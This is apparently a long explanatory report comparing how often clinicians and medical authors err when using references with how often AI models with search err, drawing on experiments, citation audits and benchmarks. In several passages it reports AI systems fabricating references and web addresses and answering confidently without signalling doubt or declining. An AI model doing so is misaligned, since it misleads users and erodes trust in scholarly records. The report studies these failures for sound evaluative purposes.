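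The benefit of professional training is less clear once people can search. In the Australian experiment, family doctors were right 41% of the time before searching and nurses 17%, but afterwards the groups no longer differed significantly. A good source could therefore make up for a lack of training, at least on questions like these. But in an experiment with emergency doctors, those who knew more beforehand also found more right answers with Google.

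Recent experiments of this kind are scarce. In one, *Investigating the role of internet-based educational application in the dental sciences* (2023), Alsaleh, Alzawawi and colleagues gave dental scenarios to 60 clinicians and students in Saudi Arabia. They marked 58% of the 180 answers right before participants used the internet and about 41% right afterwards, but in the second round an answer counted as right only if the participant also documented a relevant source. They classed 30.5% of all answers as having changed from right to wrong. A participant who gave the right answer both times but documented no source would fall into that group, so we can't determine from these scores whether searching made participants less accurate.

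### What searching does to confidence

*Can Emergency Medicine Residents Reliably Use the Internet to Answer Clinical Questions?* (2011), by Krause, Moscati and colleagues, comes close to testing whether doctors can tell which of their answers are doubtful, as one of the two advisers in the earlier example could. The researchers gave 33 residents, who are doctors in specialist training, 71 open-ended questions and asked them to answer only if they felt sure enough to act on the answer with a patient. From memory, the residents got 32% right and 28% wrong, and marked 40% as "unsure". A week later they retried the questions they had missed or marked unsure, using Google and spending about five minutes on each. This time 59% of the answers were right, 33% were wrong and 8% were unsure.

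Krause and colleagues warn that wrong answers increased while unsure ones decreased. But the 28% is a share of all 71 questions, while the 33% is a share of only the questions that each resident had not answered correctly before searching. On those questions, the residents had been wrong about 41% of the time before they searched, so Google reduced their wrong answers.

The warning about confidence is better supported. The residents marked about 59% of the remaining questions as unsure before searching and 8% afterwards. More than a third of the answers they were then prepared to use on a patient were wrong. They had reason to be careful, since they knew they had failed every one of these questions the first time. Search made them more accurate, but it also brought them closer to sounding equally sure of every answer.

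### How much depends on the source

In *Speed and Accuracy of a Point of Care Web-Based Knowledge Resource* (Cook, Enders and colleagues, 2014), 59 clinicians at the Mayo Clinic looked up answers to two questions about heart conditions. They used AskMayoExpert, the clinic's own collection of short answers reviewed by specialists, for one question and any other websites they chose for the other. The researchers varied which question went with which source. With AskMayoExpert, 90% got the first question right and 83% the second. With other websites, the figures were 48% and 53%.

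The clinicians' confidence was also more often justified when they used AskMayoExpert, the clinic's tool. When they felt at least 80% sure of an answer, they were wrong 6 times out of 50 with AskMayoExpert, compared with 13 out of 31 with other sources.

The Mayo Clinic was testing its own product with only two questions, which Cook and colleagues admit may have suited it. But everyone used both kinds of source in one sitting, so differences in skill are unlikely to explain a gap of 30 to 40 points. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center found a similar effect when it gave models summaries of the fact-checkers' own articles. People, too, do far better when someone has already found and summarized the right page.

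*Residents and Medical Students Correctly Answer Clinical Questions More Often* reports a randomized study in which 54 students, residents and senior physicians answered more questions correctly with Google or UpToDate, a commercial reference work, than with two tools for searching medical papers. In McKibbon and Fridsma's small study, however, UpToDate did poorly, as Preddie points out, and Google led to the right answer about half the time. No single source was best across these studies, and "an expert with internet access" could mean someone who is right 48% or 90% of the time on the same question.

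### How often authors misreport what they cite

The clinicians in most of these experiments only had to give an answer. Research papers also cite sources, so readers can check whether each source supports the claim it is cited for. Researchers call it a quotation error when the source doesn't support the claim, even if the paper used no quotation marks.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that had checked about 32,000 claims in medical papers against the sources cited for them. It estimates that 16.9% of the claims were wrong in some way and that 8.0% were seriously wrong. A serious error might be citing a work for a statement about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder, when the work never mentions the syndrome. A minor error might be writing "42 patients" when the source describes 42 abscesses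 in 40 patients.

Error rates vary widely between studies. Baethge and Jergas calculate that a new study of the same kind could plausibly find an overall error rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. Part of this variation probably comes from how researchers count claims. Twenty-two of the studies reported only how many cited works they had checked. Because authors often cite the same work more than once, Baethge and Jergas estimated the number of claims in those studies by assuming 1.56 per work. Those studies average 12.7%, while the ones with complete counts average 21.5%, so the true rate may well be higher than the overall average of 16.9%.

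The rate of wrong quotations has not improved since the 1980s, although editors have known about the problem for that long. Prestigious journals do only slightly better. In an earlier study by Baethge, about a fifth of the wrong quotations were highly important to the paper's message, and only 5% were negligible.

Human authors have a citation precision of roughly 83%, or 92% if only serious errors count. These figures aren't an exact match for citation precision, because many of the studies count it as an error when an author cites a review article for a finding that the review took from somewhere else, and such a citation could pass the "According to P" test. There is no human figure for citation recall, because none of the studies counted claims that should have had a citation and didn't.

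A rate per claim is also very different from a rate per paper. An article with 30 references would make about 47 claims based on them. If 8% of these were seriously wrong, and the errors were independent, only about 2% of such articles would have no serious quotation errors. Errors surely cluster in careless papers, so the real share of articles without them must be higher. But a reader who rejected every paper with a serious misquotation would probably still reject a great many. Baethge and Jergas don't recommend this, and point out that a wrong quotation doesn't automatically invalidate a paper or even the claim it supports.

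### Invented references

Human authors misdescribe real works far more often than they cite works that don't exist. In a study published in *The Lancet* in May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues checked 97 million references in about 2.5 million biomedical papers. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that they found 4,046 invented references, or about one in 24,000. Serious quotation errors are nearly 2,000 times as common.

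Invented references are becoming more common, though. About one paper in 2,828 contained at least one in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). In one 2025 paper on a type of urological surgery, 18 of the 30 references that Topaz's team could check were invented. The invented references named real urologists and fitted the paper's narrow subject, so a referee would have had to look them up to notice. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged remain uncorrected.

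The totals are probably too low. The team's software compared each reference with the database record for its PubMed number, which excluded the 23% of references without one, according to HealthDay's *audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026). A work that doesn't exist has no number of its own, so many invented references are probably in the excluded group. However, about 9% of the references the software flagged were false alarms.

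AI seems the most likely cause of the rise in fake citations. Language models are known for inventing plausible references, and chatbots became widely available in late 2022 and 2023. Allowing for the months between writing and publication, Topaz and colleagues would expect papers written with chatbots to appear from mid-2024. Eye on Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature* (2026) reports that the rise was steepest from about then.

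This evidence is still circumstantial, and Practical Neurology notes that the audit couldn't determine the cause. Topaz and colleagues also mention two other possible causes: paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts) and changes in which journals the database covers. They found signs of paper mills, such as 11 papers in one surgical journal that shared two core authors and contained 15 invented references in total. A paper mill may also use a chatbot, in which case both explanations would be right. AI use probably explains much of the rise, but the audit couldn't measure its share.

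Human authors' accuracy will be harder to measure from now on, because a paper from 2026 may contain a model's mistakes under a human name. Baethge and Jergas suggest that their estimate may be among the last that AI has hardly affected. Older papers are therefore a better measure of what people do by themselves.

### From these figures to a yardstick

Sandberg's hypothetical 50% human error rate is realistic for some tasks. In the five before-and-after experiments, people who had just searched were wrong between 24% and 59% of the time. Anyone who faults a model because they assume a professional with references would nearly always be right is holding it to a standard that these professionals didn't meet. But none of them had to trace a news excerpt to its publisher, so the figures don't show how well people would do on the Tow Center's task.

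These results are also a poor guide to how well an expert can do. Most of the participants were generalists or trainees, and the questions ranged widely. A cardiologist answering cardiology questions would presumably do better, as would a doctor who could phone a colleague, as physicians often do. But several design choices favoured the participants. Guessing at yes/no questions gets about half of them right, and many of the volunteers in McKibbon's two studies already spent time rating medical research.

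Physicians in these experiments worked quickly, much as clinicians do in ordinary practice. Those who finished the 2013 study in one sitting took 25 minutes on average to answer 14 questions twice and run four searches. Van der Vegt and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which clinicians spent less than five minutes, on average, pursuing a question about a patient. The experiments may therefore be a fairly good measure of what a busy doctor does, but a poor measure of what a doctor could do with several hours.

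The age of the tools is harder to allow for. Apart from the dental study, the experiments took place between about 2000 and 2012. Search engines have improved since, but it is unclear whether clinicians have improved with them. Earlier studies outside medicine have had conflicting results on whether people perform better with a better search engine, and van der Vegt and colleagues designed an experiment with 96 clinicians and students partly because nobody had tested this in medicine.

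Quotation errors raise a different problem, because a published paper isn't advice to a client. Its authors had months to write it, and referees and editors read it before publication, so a doctor's quick summary of the literature may be less accurate. But many citations only support background remarks, and an author may take less care over these than a doctor takes over a dose. The 16.9% measures how often professionals misreport their reading when they have little reason to expect a check, and it can't be converted into a rate of bad advice.

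Finally, people who have references don't always use them. In three US studies that van der Vegt and colleagues cite, clinicians never answered 45%, 64% and 70% of the questions that came up in their work. In the more recent *Information‐seeking behaviour of primary care clinicians in Singapore at the point‐of‐care* (2024), clinicians answered about half of their questions during the session in which they arose. The experiments told people to search and then scored the result, but in an ordinary consultation, a doctor who could look something up often answers from memory.

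## How often models with search are wrong

In the before-and-after experiments, clinicians who had just looked something up were wrong between 24% and 59% of the time. Published error rates for models with search range more widely, from about 5% to over 60%. Much of that range comes from very different tasks and definitions of error rather than from how good the models are. Most of the models below now have successors, and the results from 2024 and early 2025 no longer describe current models.

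### Questions with one short answer

The lowest error rates come from SimpleQA, whose questions each have a single short answer. Fan and colleagues cite scores of 90% for GPT-4o Search Preview and 95.1% for GPT-5 with search when it reasons before answering. SimpleQA itself has an estimated error rate of about 3%, so even a perfect model might score only 97%, and GPT-5's real error rate may be nearer 2% than 5%. Scores this close to the maximum are little help in telling which of two good models is better. Fan and colleagues think such questions are easy for a model with search because it only has to find one undisputed fact.

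*The FACTS Leaderboard*, by Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues at Google (2025), describes a test with harder searches, FACTS Search. Its 1,884 questions usually take more than one step. The researchers made about half of them by taking simple questions about obscure subjects and replacing a name with a description. For instance, "What is the birthplace of John Lennon" would become a question about the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse. Another question requires identifying three Olympic boxers, finding their birth years and adding them up (the answer is 5821). Three people checked every reference answer, and all the models used the same search engine, Brave.

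The table shows six of the fifteen models that the group had tested by December 2025. The last column is 100% minus the other two.

| Model | Right | Declined to answer | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.8% | 4.4% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5 | 77.7% | 9.1% | 13.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.2% | 16.9% | 9.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 65.0% | 26.9% | 8.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64.6% | 3.7% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 62.4% | 13.0% | 24.6% |

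Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4.1 were right almost equally often, but GPT-4.1 gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. Opus 4.1's error rate is 35.0% if every question it didn't answer correctly counts as an error, but 8.1% if only false answers count. The second rate is lower than Gemini 3 Pro's, even though Gemini 3 Pro is at the top of the table. GPT-5.1 was wrong nearly twice as often as the older GPT-5.

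These rates are high partly because the researchers chose questions that are hard for models. They dropped every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without search. They also dropped any question combining several Wikipedia pages if a Gemini model could answer it with search. This selection probably puts Google's own models at a disadvantage, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did come last of the fifteen, with 60.0% right. Models should fail less often on ordinary questions. GPT-5 missed 4.9% of the questions on SimpleQA and 22.3% on this test. The two tests may have used different settings, but the difficulty of the questions seems the most likely reason for most of the gap.

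Neither test checks citations. A model gets full marks if its answer matches the reference answer, even if it found the answer on a joke website or never read the page it links to.

### Tracing a quotation to its article

The 60% figure that prompted Sandberg's question also comes from a test with one right answer per question, but the task was unusual. The Tow Center's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports on 1,600 queries from February 2025. The researchers gave each of eight tools excerpts from 200 articles, ten from each of 20 news publishers, and checked whether the tool found the right article, publisher and web address.

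An answer that got some of these right and others wrong counted as "partially incorrect", and the overall figure presumably includes such answers. This matters a great deal for some tools. Grok 3 had the worst error rate, 94%, but 154 of its 200 links led to error pages, and it often gave a made-up address for an article it had identified correctly. The 94% therefore overstates how bad Grok 3 was for a reader who wanted only the name of the article, but not for one who wanted to open it.

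Perplexity did best, with 37% of its answers wrong. ChatGPT was wrong about 134 of the 200 excerpts, yet it expressed doubt in only 15 of its answers and never declined to answer. Microsoft's Copilot declined more questions than it answered. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more right answers than the free versions, but also more wrong ones, because they declined less often. As in FACTS Search, the ranking depends on how one judges a tool for declining to answer.

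Blocked access explains some of the failures. Many of the publishers tell the AI companies' crawlers (the programs that collect web pages) to stay away. The Tow Center expected the tools to decline to identify articles they couldn't reach, but most of them guessed. Blocked access can't explain all the failures, though, because Gemini gave only one completely correct answer in 200 attempts even though ten of the 20 publishers let its crawler in, and Copilot often declined to answer when none of them blocked it.

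Sandberg wanted to know how people would do on the same task. This test doesn't seem to have included people, but the researchers picked excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among the first three results. Anyone who pasted an excerpt into Google would have seen the right page, and would mainly have had to avoid picking a copy on another site. People would probably be wrong far less than 60% of the time, so the tools' record on this task looks poor even by a human standard.

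The same choice of excerpts makes the figure a bad guide to other tasks. Keyword search handles long verbatim quotations very well, but a tool that turns the excerpt into its own short query, or searches by meaning, may lose that advantage. The Tow Center, which tested eight products in February 2025, acknowledges that its design may not reflect how people normally use them and warns against extending the results to all models.

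### Long answers on specialist subjects

HalluHard, which Fan and colleagues released in February 2026, has questions closer to those people ask a lawyer or doctor, which rarely have one-line answers. It has 950 opening questions, 250 each on law, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Most of the legal questions come from a set that Magesh and colleagues used to test commercial legal research tools. In one legal question, a man on trial for assaulting a nurse wants a witness to testify that, the night before, the defendant spoke of going to visit his mother a thousand miles away. The model has to say whether the testimony is admissible. Half of the research questions are based on papers with more than 1,000 citations and half on papers with between 5 and 30, about which a model is likely to have learned much less.

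After the model's first answer, a second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, one at a time, so each conversation contains three answers. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources. For law, research and medicine, the researchers used 100 conversations per subject and graded five randomly chosen claims from each answer, for a total of up to 1,500 claims per subject. For programming, they graded whole answers.

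The researchers tested two models both with and without search.

| Share that failed | Opus 4.5 without search | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 without search | GPT-5.2 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law (claims) | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research (claims) | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine (claims) | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming (answers) | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
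| Average of the four | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

The fall from 60.0% to 30.2% is the best-known result, though it combines results graded by claim with results graded by whole answer. On the three subjects graded by claim, Opus 4.5's average fell from 71.5% to 30.6%, and GPT-5.2's from 60.9% to 45.7%. When 84% of a model's claims about research fail without search, that doesn't mean 84% of them are false, because the model had to name a source for each claim from memory and describe what the source contains. Few people could do that for a paper with a dozen citations.

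Search helped much less in law. Opus 4.5 improved by about 12 points, and GPT-5.2 did two points worse, which could easily be chance. Without search, both models already did far better on law than on research or medicine, so there were fewer errors for search to correct. In programming, Opus 4.5 did slightly worse with search, which could also be chance, while GPT-5.2 failed half as often.

For research questions, Fan and colleagues measured bad references separately from content that the source didn't support. With search, the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a bad reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share with unsupported content fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. GPT-5.2's bad references fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but its unsupported content fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%.

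Opus 4.5's total failure rate with search was 29.6%, almost the same as its rate for content alone, so nearly all of the claims with a bad reference must also have had unsupported content. About seven in every 100 of its claims had a reference that was wrong in some way. Another 23 or so cited a real work and described it correctly, but attributed something to it that it doesn't fully support. For GPT-5.2, about 46 in every 100 claims were of this second kind. A reader who only checks that the cited paper exists will miss most of the failures. That check was much more useful before models could search.

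One cause of these errors is that the models couldn't open PDFs from the links their searches returned. Much academic work is available mainly as PDFs, so the models had to describe papers they had seen only in part. GPT-5.2 cited more research papers than Claude did, so this probably hurt it more and may explain part of the gap between the two models.

Models tend to fail more often as a conversation gets longer. The failure rate rose with each answer in the three subjects that require citations, but it fell in programming because those conversations usually started with a broad request and narrowed to a small repair. Between 3% and 20% of the bad references in a model's first answer appeared again later, apparently because the model builds on its own earlier text. A test that stops after one answer will therefore miss some of the errors that users would see in a longer conversation.

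A model's error rate can also depend on how much it reasons before answering. Without search, GPT-5.2 failed on 46.4% of legal claims when it answered immediately, 28.8% with a little reasoning, 33.5% with a moderate amount and 25.7% with a lot. Opus 4.5 stayed near 45% whatever the setting. An error rate reported for GPT-5.2 without its reasoning setting could be off by 20 points.

Larger and newer models generally did better. Without search, the average failure rate was 85.1% for the smallest version of GPT-5, 71.8% for the standard version and 58.8% for GPT-5.2. If the pattern has held, models from late 2026 should fail less often than Opus 4.5 did. It is hard to guess how much less often, partly because the failures that remain with search seem to depend on whether a model can open and read the full source.

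### Google's AI Overviews

HalluHard's questions are difficult by design. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) examined how often a search product fails on what people actually look up, using 55,393 searches from Google's lists of trending queries between 13 March and 21 April 2026. An AI Overview, the summary that Google sometimes places above its search results, appeared for 13.7% of the searches and for 64.7% of those phrased as questions.

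A judge model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split the overviews into 98,020 claims, about 13 per overview, and compared each claim with the text of the pages the overview cited.

| Verdict | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directly supported | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| Loosely supported | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars will end around 10:30 p.m. (a source gives that time for 2025) |
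| Not addressed | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS (no cited page mentions AXS) |
| Contradicted | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon (the sources describe a flight around it without entering orbit) |
| Sources conflict | 1.4% | The film *Good Grief* dates from 2024 (one cited page has 2023) |

The last three rows make up the 11.0% of claims that Xu and colleagues class as unsupported. Most of these are details that the cited pages don't mention, and few contradict a source outright. Many of the unmentioned details may be true. AXS may well sell Coachella tickets, for example, but a reader can't confirm that by following the links.

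Some of the researchers' choices lower the rate. They count loosely supported claims as supported, including the one about when the Oscars end, which HalluHard's judge would probably have rejected. Counting such claims as failures raises the rate to 15.4%. A claim also passes if any of the cited pages supports it, and a typical overview cites eight. Another choice raises the rate. The researchers couldn't reliably collect text from social media, so they left out sites such as YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. Those three account for about 13% of the citations, and some of the claims that no page seemed to address may have come from a video or a post.

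Two people regraded 100 of the judge's verdicts, 20 of each kind, and disagreed with two. They confirmed all 60 verdicts that a claim was unsupported, so there is little sign that the judge rejected supported claims. Both mistakes were among the 40 verdicts that a claim was supported. Forty is a small sample of these verdicts, which cover 89% of all claims. If one in 20 of them were wrong, as in this sample, the true rate of unsupported claims would be about 15% instead of 11%. Still, the judge agreed with people more often than HalluHard's judge did, perhaps because it is easier to check who won an Oscar than what a physics paper argues.

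The 11% failure rate was measured mostly on light subjects, with sport accounting for 37% of the overviews and entertainment for 18%. Only 74 of the 7,583 overviews, about 1%, came from searches in the health category. Google presents the overviews as less prone to hallucination than other products based on language models, because they summarize pages that its search has found. Comparing the 11% rate with HalluHard's 30% can't confirm this, because nobody tested the overviews on specialist questions, such as ones about kinase inhibitors or the law of evidence.

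### Why the rates run from 5% to over 60%

The next table puts the main results together, with the medical study by Wu and colleagues, whose method also goes by the name SourceCheckup.

| Test | Models and date | Failure rate | Unit | What counts as a failure | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA with search | GPT-5, 2025 | 4.9% | Answer | No match with the reference answer | One undisputed fact |
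| AI Overviews | Google, spring 2026 | 11.0% | Claim | No support in any of the cited pages, or conflicting support | Trending searches, mostly sport and entertainment |
| FACTS Search | 15 models, December 2025 | 16% to 40% | Answer | No right answer, including when the model declines | Several steps, selected for difficulty |
| Medical references | GPT-4 with search, early 2024 | About 30% | Claim | No support in the cited source | Medical questions |
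| HalluHard | Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, February 2026 | 30.2% and 38.2% | Claim, or answer for programming | Bad reference or content not fully supported | Specialist questions with follow-ups |
| News excerpts | Eight tools, February 2025 | Over 60% (37% to 94%) | Answer | Wrong article, publisher or link | Trace a quotation to its article |

Error rates depend heavily on the difficulty of the questions. Fan and colleagues note that even without search, models in the GPT-5 family hallucinate on only about 1% of claims in LongFact, a test about well-documented topics. On HalluHard, also without search, the standard GPT-5 had an average failure rate of 71.8%. Part of that gap exists because HalluHard also requires a correct citation for each claim, but no plausible difference in grading would explain all of it. A model that is nearly flawless on subjects covered by many web pages can be unreliable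 on those covered by few.

Whether a study counts claims or answers matters most when the answers are long, as Google's overviews are. If one claim in nine fails independently of the others, about 78% of overviews with 13 claims will contain at least one failure. That share would be lower if failures clustered in the same overviews.

Even researchers may confuse rates per answer with rates per statement. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work as finding that between 50% and 90% of statements from models with web access lacked full support. Wu and colleagues give the same range for whole answers, across several models, not all of which could search. If Xu and colleagues are citing that work, they have turned a rate per answer into a rate per statement, which makes AI Overviews look better by comparison than they should.

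Changing the definition of error has a smaller effect, but one still large enough to reverse a ranking. It changes the error rate of Claude Opus 4.1 on FACTS Search from 35.0% to 8.1%, and that of the overviews from 11.0% to 15.4%.

The effect of a model's age is harder to separate from the other factors. On FACTS Search, where the questions stay the same, Gemini 3 Pro was right 83.8% of the time and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 63.9%. Across different tests, changes in the questions and the judging can hide such improvement. GPT-4 failed on about 30% of its medical statements in early 2024. Two years later, Opus 4.5 failed on 29.2% of its medical claims, and GPT-5.2's rate was 48.8%. Harder questions and a stricter judge are far more likely to explain the later results than a lack of progress or a decline.

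### Which rates can be set beside human quotation errors

The quotation error rates for medical authors, 16.9% overall and 8.0% for serious errors, are shares of claims that the cited source doesn't support. A model's error rate is comparable only if it measures roughly the same thing. The results for SimpleQA, FACTS Search and the news excerpts aren't comparable, because they are rates per answer and don't measure whether a source supports a claim. Results like those of SimpleQA and FACTS Search are better compared with the experiments in which clinicians searched for answers, though the questions differ. HalluHard's programming results aren't comparable with the quotation error rates either, and neither is its overall average, because it includes them.

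HalluHard's results for research questions come closest. Its judge only grades claims that come with a reference, just as the studies of quotation errors do, and both count minor discrepancies as errors. On the face of it, Opus 4.5's 29.5% is much worse than the authors' 16.9%. But HalluHard's judge disagreed with people about content roughly 12% of the time. If it makes mistakes equally often in both directions, the true rate *e* follows from the reported one:

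$$e = \frac{0.295 - 0.12}{1 - 0.12 - 0.12} \approx 0.23$$

A rate of 23% is close to the 21.5% average in the human studies that counted every claim. The same correction leaves GPT-5.2 at about 52%, far worse than either human figure. The correction is rough because it relies on a small check of the judge, whose mistakes may not cancel out. The tasks also favour the human authors, who chose their topics, knew their field and had months to write, while the models had to answer questions that researchers picked partly for their obscurity.

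Google's overviews seem to do better than the authors, with an error rate of 11.0% against 16.9%, but this comparison is looser. The judge counted every claim in an overview, cited or not, while nobody has counted the unsupported claims for which human authors gave no source. On the other hand, a claim in an overview could be supported by any of the pages the overview cited, while a medical author has to be right about one particular work. For serious errors, the nearest equivalent is the 9.7% of claims that the cited pages either contradict or don't address, which is close to the authors' 8.0%. But the overviews were mostly about sport and entertainment, and a score is surely easier to report correctly than the result of a clinical trial.

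The medical study of GPT-4 is closest to the human studies in subject and unit, and its 30% error rate is nearly twice the rate for human authors. But it tested a model from early 2024, so it can't show how current models compare.

In HalluHard, Opus 4.5 with search gave a bad reference for 7.0% of its research claims, while the audit in *The Lancet* found an invented reference about once in 24,000. Comparing the two figures is misleading because HalluHard's also covers real works cited with wrong details, which the audit didn't count.

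## Tests that give people and models the same questions

A few researchers have given people and models the same questions, which avoids the rough corrections needed to compare separate studies. Their experiments come closest to what Sandberg asked for, though most of the models tested are now at least two years old.

### What a fair comparison needs

In a fair comparison, people need the same questions, sources as good as the model's, and a realistic amount of time. If the claim is about experts, the participants should know the subject and have a reason to try. Graders shouldn't know which answers came from a person.

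Published comparisons often fail on these points. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) mention an image classifier that was reported to exceed human performance, although only one person had been tested. They advise researchers to match the trials given to people and algorithms, to report how expert the participants were and how much their scores varied, and to recruit people from outside the research team. They also point out that people, unlike algorithms, tire during a long test, which can lower their scores for reasons unrelated to skill.

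*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists what AI developers should report when they test a model for dangerous chemical or biological knowledge. For human baselines, it draws on guidance by K. Wei and colleagues (2025). Developers should report how many people took part, what qualified them, how the researchers recruited them, how long they had, what they could look up and what reward they had for doing well. People who lack time, tools or motivation will set an artificially low baseline, which makes a model look more alarming than it should in research on dangerous knowledge and more trustworthy than it should in a comparison with experts.

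Equal time is hard to define. A model may answer within seconds, but giving a lawyer only that long would show nothing useful. Giving people the time they would have at work makes more sense, but that time varies. A model might beat a busy doctor and lose to one with a free afternoon.

Researchers also have to decide how to combine the scores of several people. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems design experiments in AI research, uses the best human attempt at each task. Its organizers recruited 24 people with experience in the subject of their task and paid them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field. At least two of them then attempted each task, with the same computing budget, time limit and coding assistant as the AI. On a pass/fail task, counting the best attempt can raise the human score a great deal. If each of *k* experts succeeds with probability *p*, independently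 of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

so two experts who each succeed 60% of the time would have a combined score of 84%. *TasteVal* is about designing experiments and not about looking things up, but few tests of search have taken as much trouble over the human side.

### Open-book tests, and what closed-book tests are still for

Testing models with their tools on matches how people use the product, and it can also change whether the model or the human expert does better. In *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024), scientists preferred GPT-4o's answers to those of human experts 32% of the time when the model wrote from memory, and 70% of the time when it worked inside a system that searched the scientific literature.

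An open-book score reflects both the model's ability and the quality of its search engine and sources. A professional's advice also depends on the library, and the client gets the combination. Whether this mixture is a problem depends on what one wants to know. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites Firestone's distinction between performance, which is what someone does on a test, and competence, which the test's conditions can hide. A person choosing an adviser mostly cares about performance, but a developer who wants to know why a system fails has to test its parts separately.

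Closed-book tests show how much of a score comes from searching and what users get when automatic routing doesn't trigger a search. They can also reveal whether a set of questions is good. For example, Froma, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants*, asked three models about a 400-page flight manual without giving them the manual. The models generally failed, so the questions couldn't easily be answered from memory.

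A closed-book test also measures knowledge that people need in order to use what they find. GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions that experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote so that a web search wouldn't give away the answer. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), highly skilled people from outside the subject got 34% right, despite spending over 30 minutes on average with unrestricted web access. People who had a PhD in the subject, or were working towards one, got 65%, or 74% without the questions they later judged to be flawed. With four options, guessing gets 25%. If people either know an answer or guess, the share they know is

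$$k = \frac{s - 0.25}{0.75}$$

where *s* is their score. That gives 12% for the non-experts and 53% for the experts. Half an hour on the internet did very little to turn an intelligent outsider into an expert.

The gap would presumably be smaller on questions not designed to defeat a search. In the Australian experiment with clinicians, nurses caught up with family doctors once both could look things up. But the GPQA results are a reason to be careful with the phrase "an expert with internet access", because expertise may matter more than internet access.

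Developers often test models on GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of 198 questions. GPT-4 got 39% of them right when the benchmark came out, and later models have scored much higher. The subset is poorly suited to comparing models with people because a question qualified only if both of the experts who tried it were right and most of the non-experts were wrong, which gives those experts a perfect score by design.

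### Six experts and ten models with one database

The wildlife conservation study by Iyer and colleagues meets more of the conditions for a fair comparison than most studies do. Their database, Conservation Evidence, has a page for each of 2,250 conservation actions that at least one study has tested. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote multiple-choice questions from these pages. Automatic filters removed questions that had several correct options or whose wording gave away the answer, leaving 1,867.

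Two members of the database's team chose 45 questions for the comparison with people and checked that each was clear and had a single correct answer. Six of their colleagues answered them between August and October 2024. Ten models answered those 45 and the full set of 1,867. The table shows how the strongest and weakest models did on the full set under each of the six conditions.

| Condition | What the model received | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
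|---|---|---|---|
| Closed book | Only the question | 69.8% | 62.6% |
| Sparse retrieval | Two documents found by keywords | 83.2% | 73.9% |
| Dense retrieval | Two documents found by meaning | 86.1% | 77.8% |
| Hybrid retrieval | Two documents that a reranker chose from up to ten | 90.2% | 80.1% |
| Confused | The right document and a random one on the same topic | 94.4% | 86.1% |
| Oracle | Only the right document | 95.3% | 90.4% |

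Comparing the conditions helps separate search failures from reading failures. GPT-4o got 9.8% of the questions wrong with hybrid retrieval and 4.7% wrong when given the right document, so roughly half of its errors came from not having that document. Some of the other half may be due to flawed questions, since nobody had checked them by hand. On the 45 questions that had been checked by hand, GPT-4o made no mistakes when it had the right document.

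An irrelevant document lowered GPT-4o's score by only 0.9 points, but it lowered the much smaller Llama model's score by 4.3. The closed-book scores look surprisingly high for such a specialized subject. Guessing explains some of this, and the models may have seen the database in training, since it is free to read online.

On the 45 questions, the experts averaged 94.8%, with individual scores from 91.1% to 97.8%. With hybrid retrieval, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B each scored 97.8%. The experts linked to the right page 87.8% of the time, and hybrid retrieval found it 88.9% of the time. Keyword search alone found it 71.1% of the time, significantly less often than the experts. People and models both chose the right answer more often than the right page, probably because related pages overlap.

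GPT-4o answered 44 of 45 questions correctly (97.8%) and the experts averaged about 42.7, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. With so few questions, GPT-4o's underlying accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 88% to nearly 100%. The study therefore shows that the best models and the experts were close, but it can't show that they were equal. GPT-4o and Llama 70B were also the best of ten models, which together averaged 92.9%, slightly below the experts. The smallest Llama model scored 86.7%, significantly worse than the experts.

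The six experts helped to build the database, and Iyer and colleagues expect that ordinary conservationists would take longer to find answers in it. A model that keeps up with these experts has therefore met a high standard. But the result is weaker because the experts were also colleagues of the people running the study, which Cowley and colleagues advise against. Iyer and colleagues argue that nobody else could represent expert use of this database.

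A larger limitation is that a model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the questions from the documents. Each question therefore has an answer, usually on exactly one page, which isn't always true of practitioners' questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet doesn't seem to have gained much of an advantage, since its score of 93.3% was in the middle of the group. But any model may find such questions easier than the ones people ask. The multiple-choice format also removes the risk that a model will add something false to a right answer.

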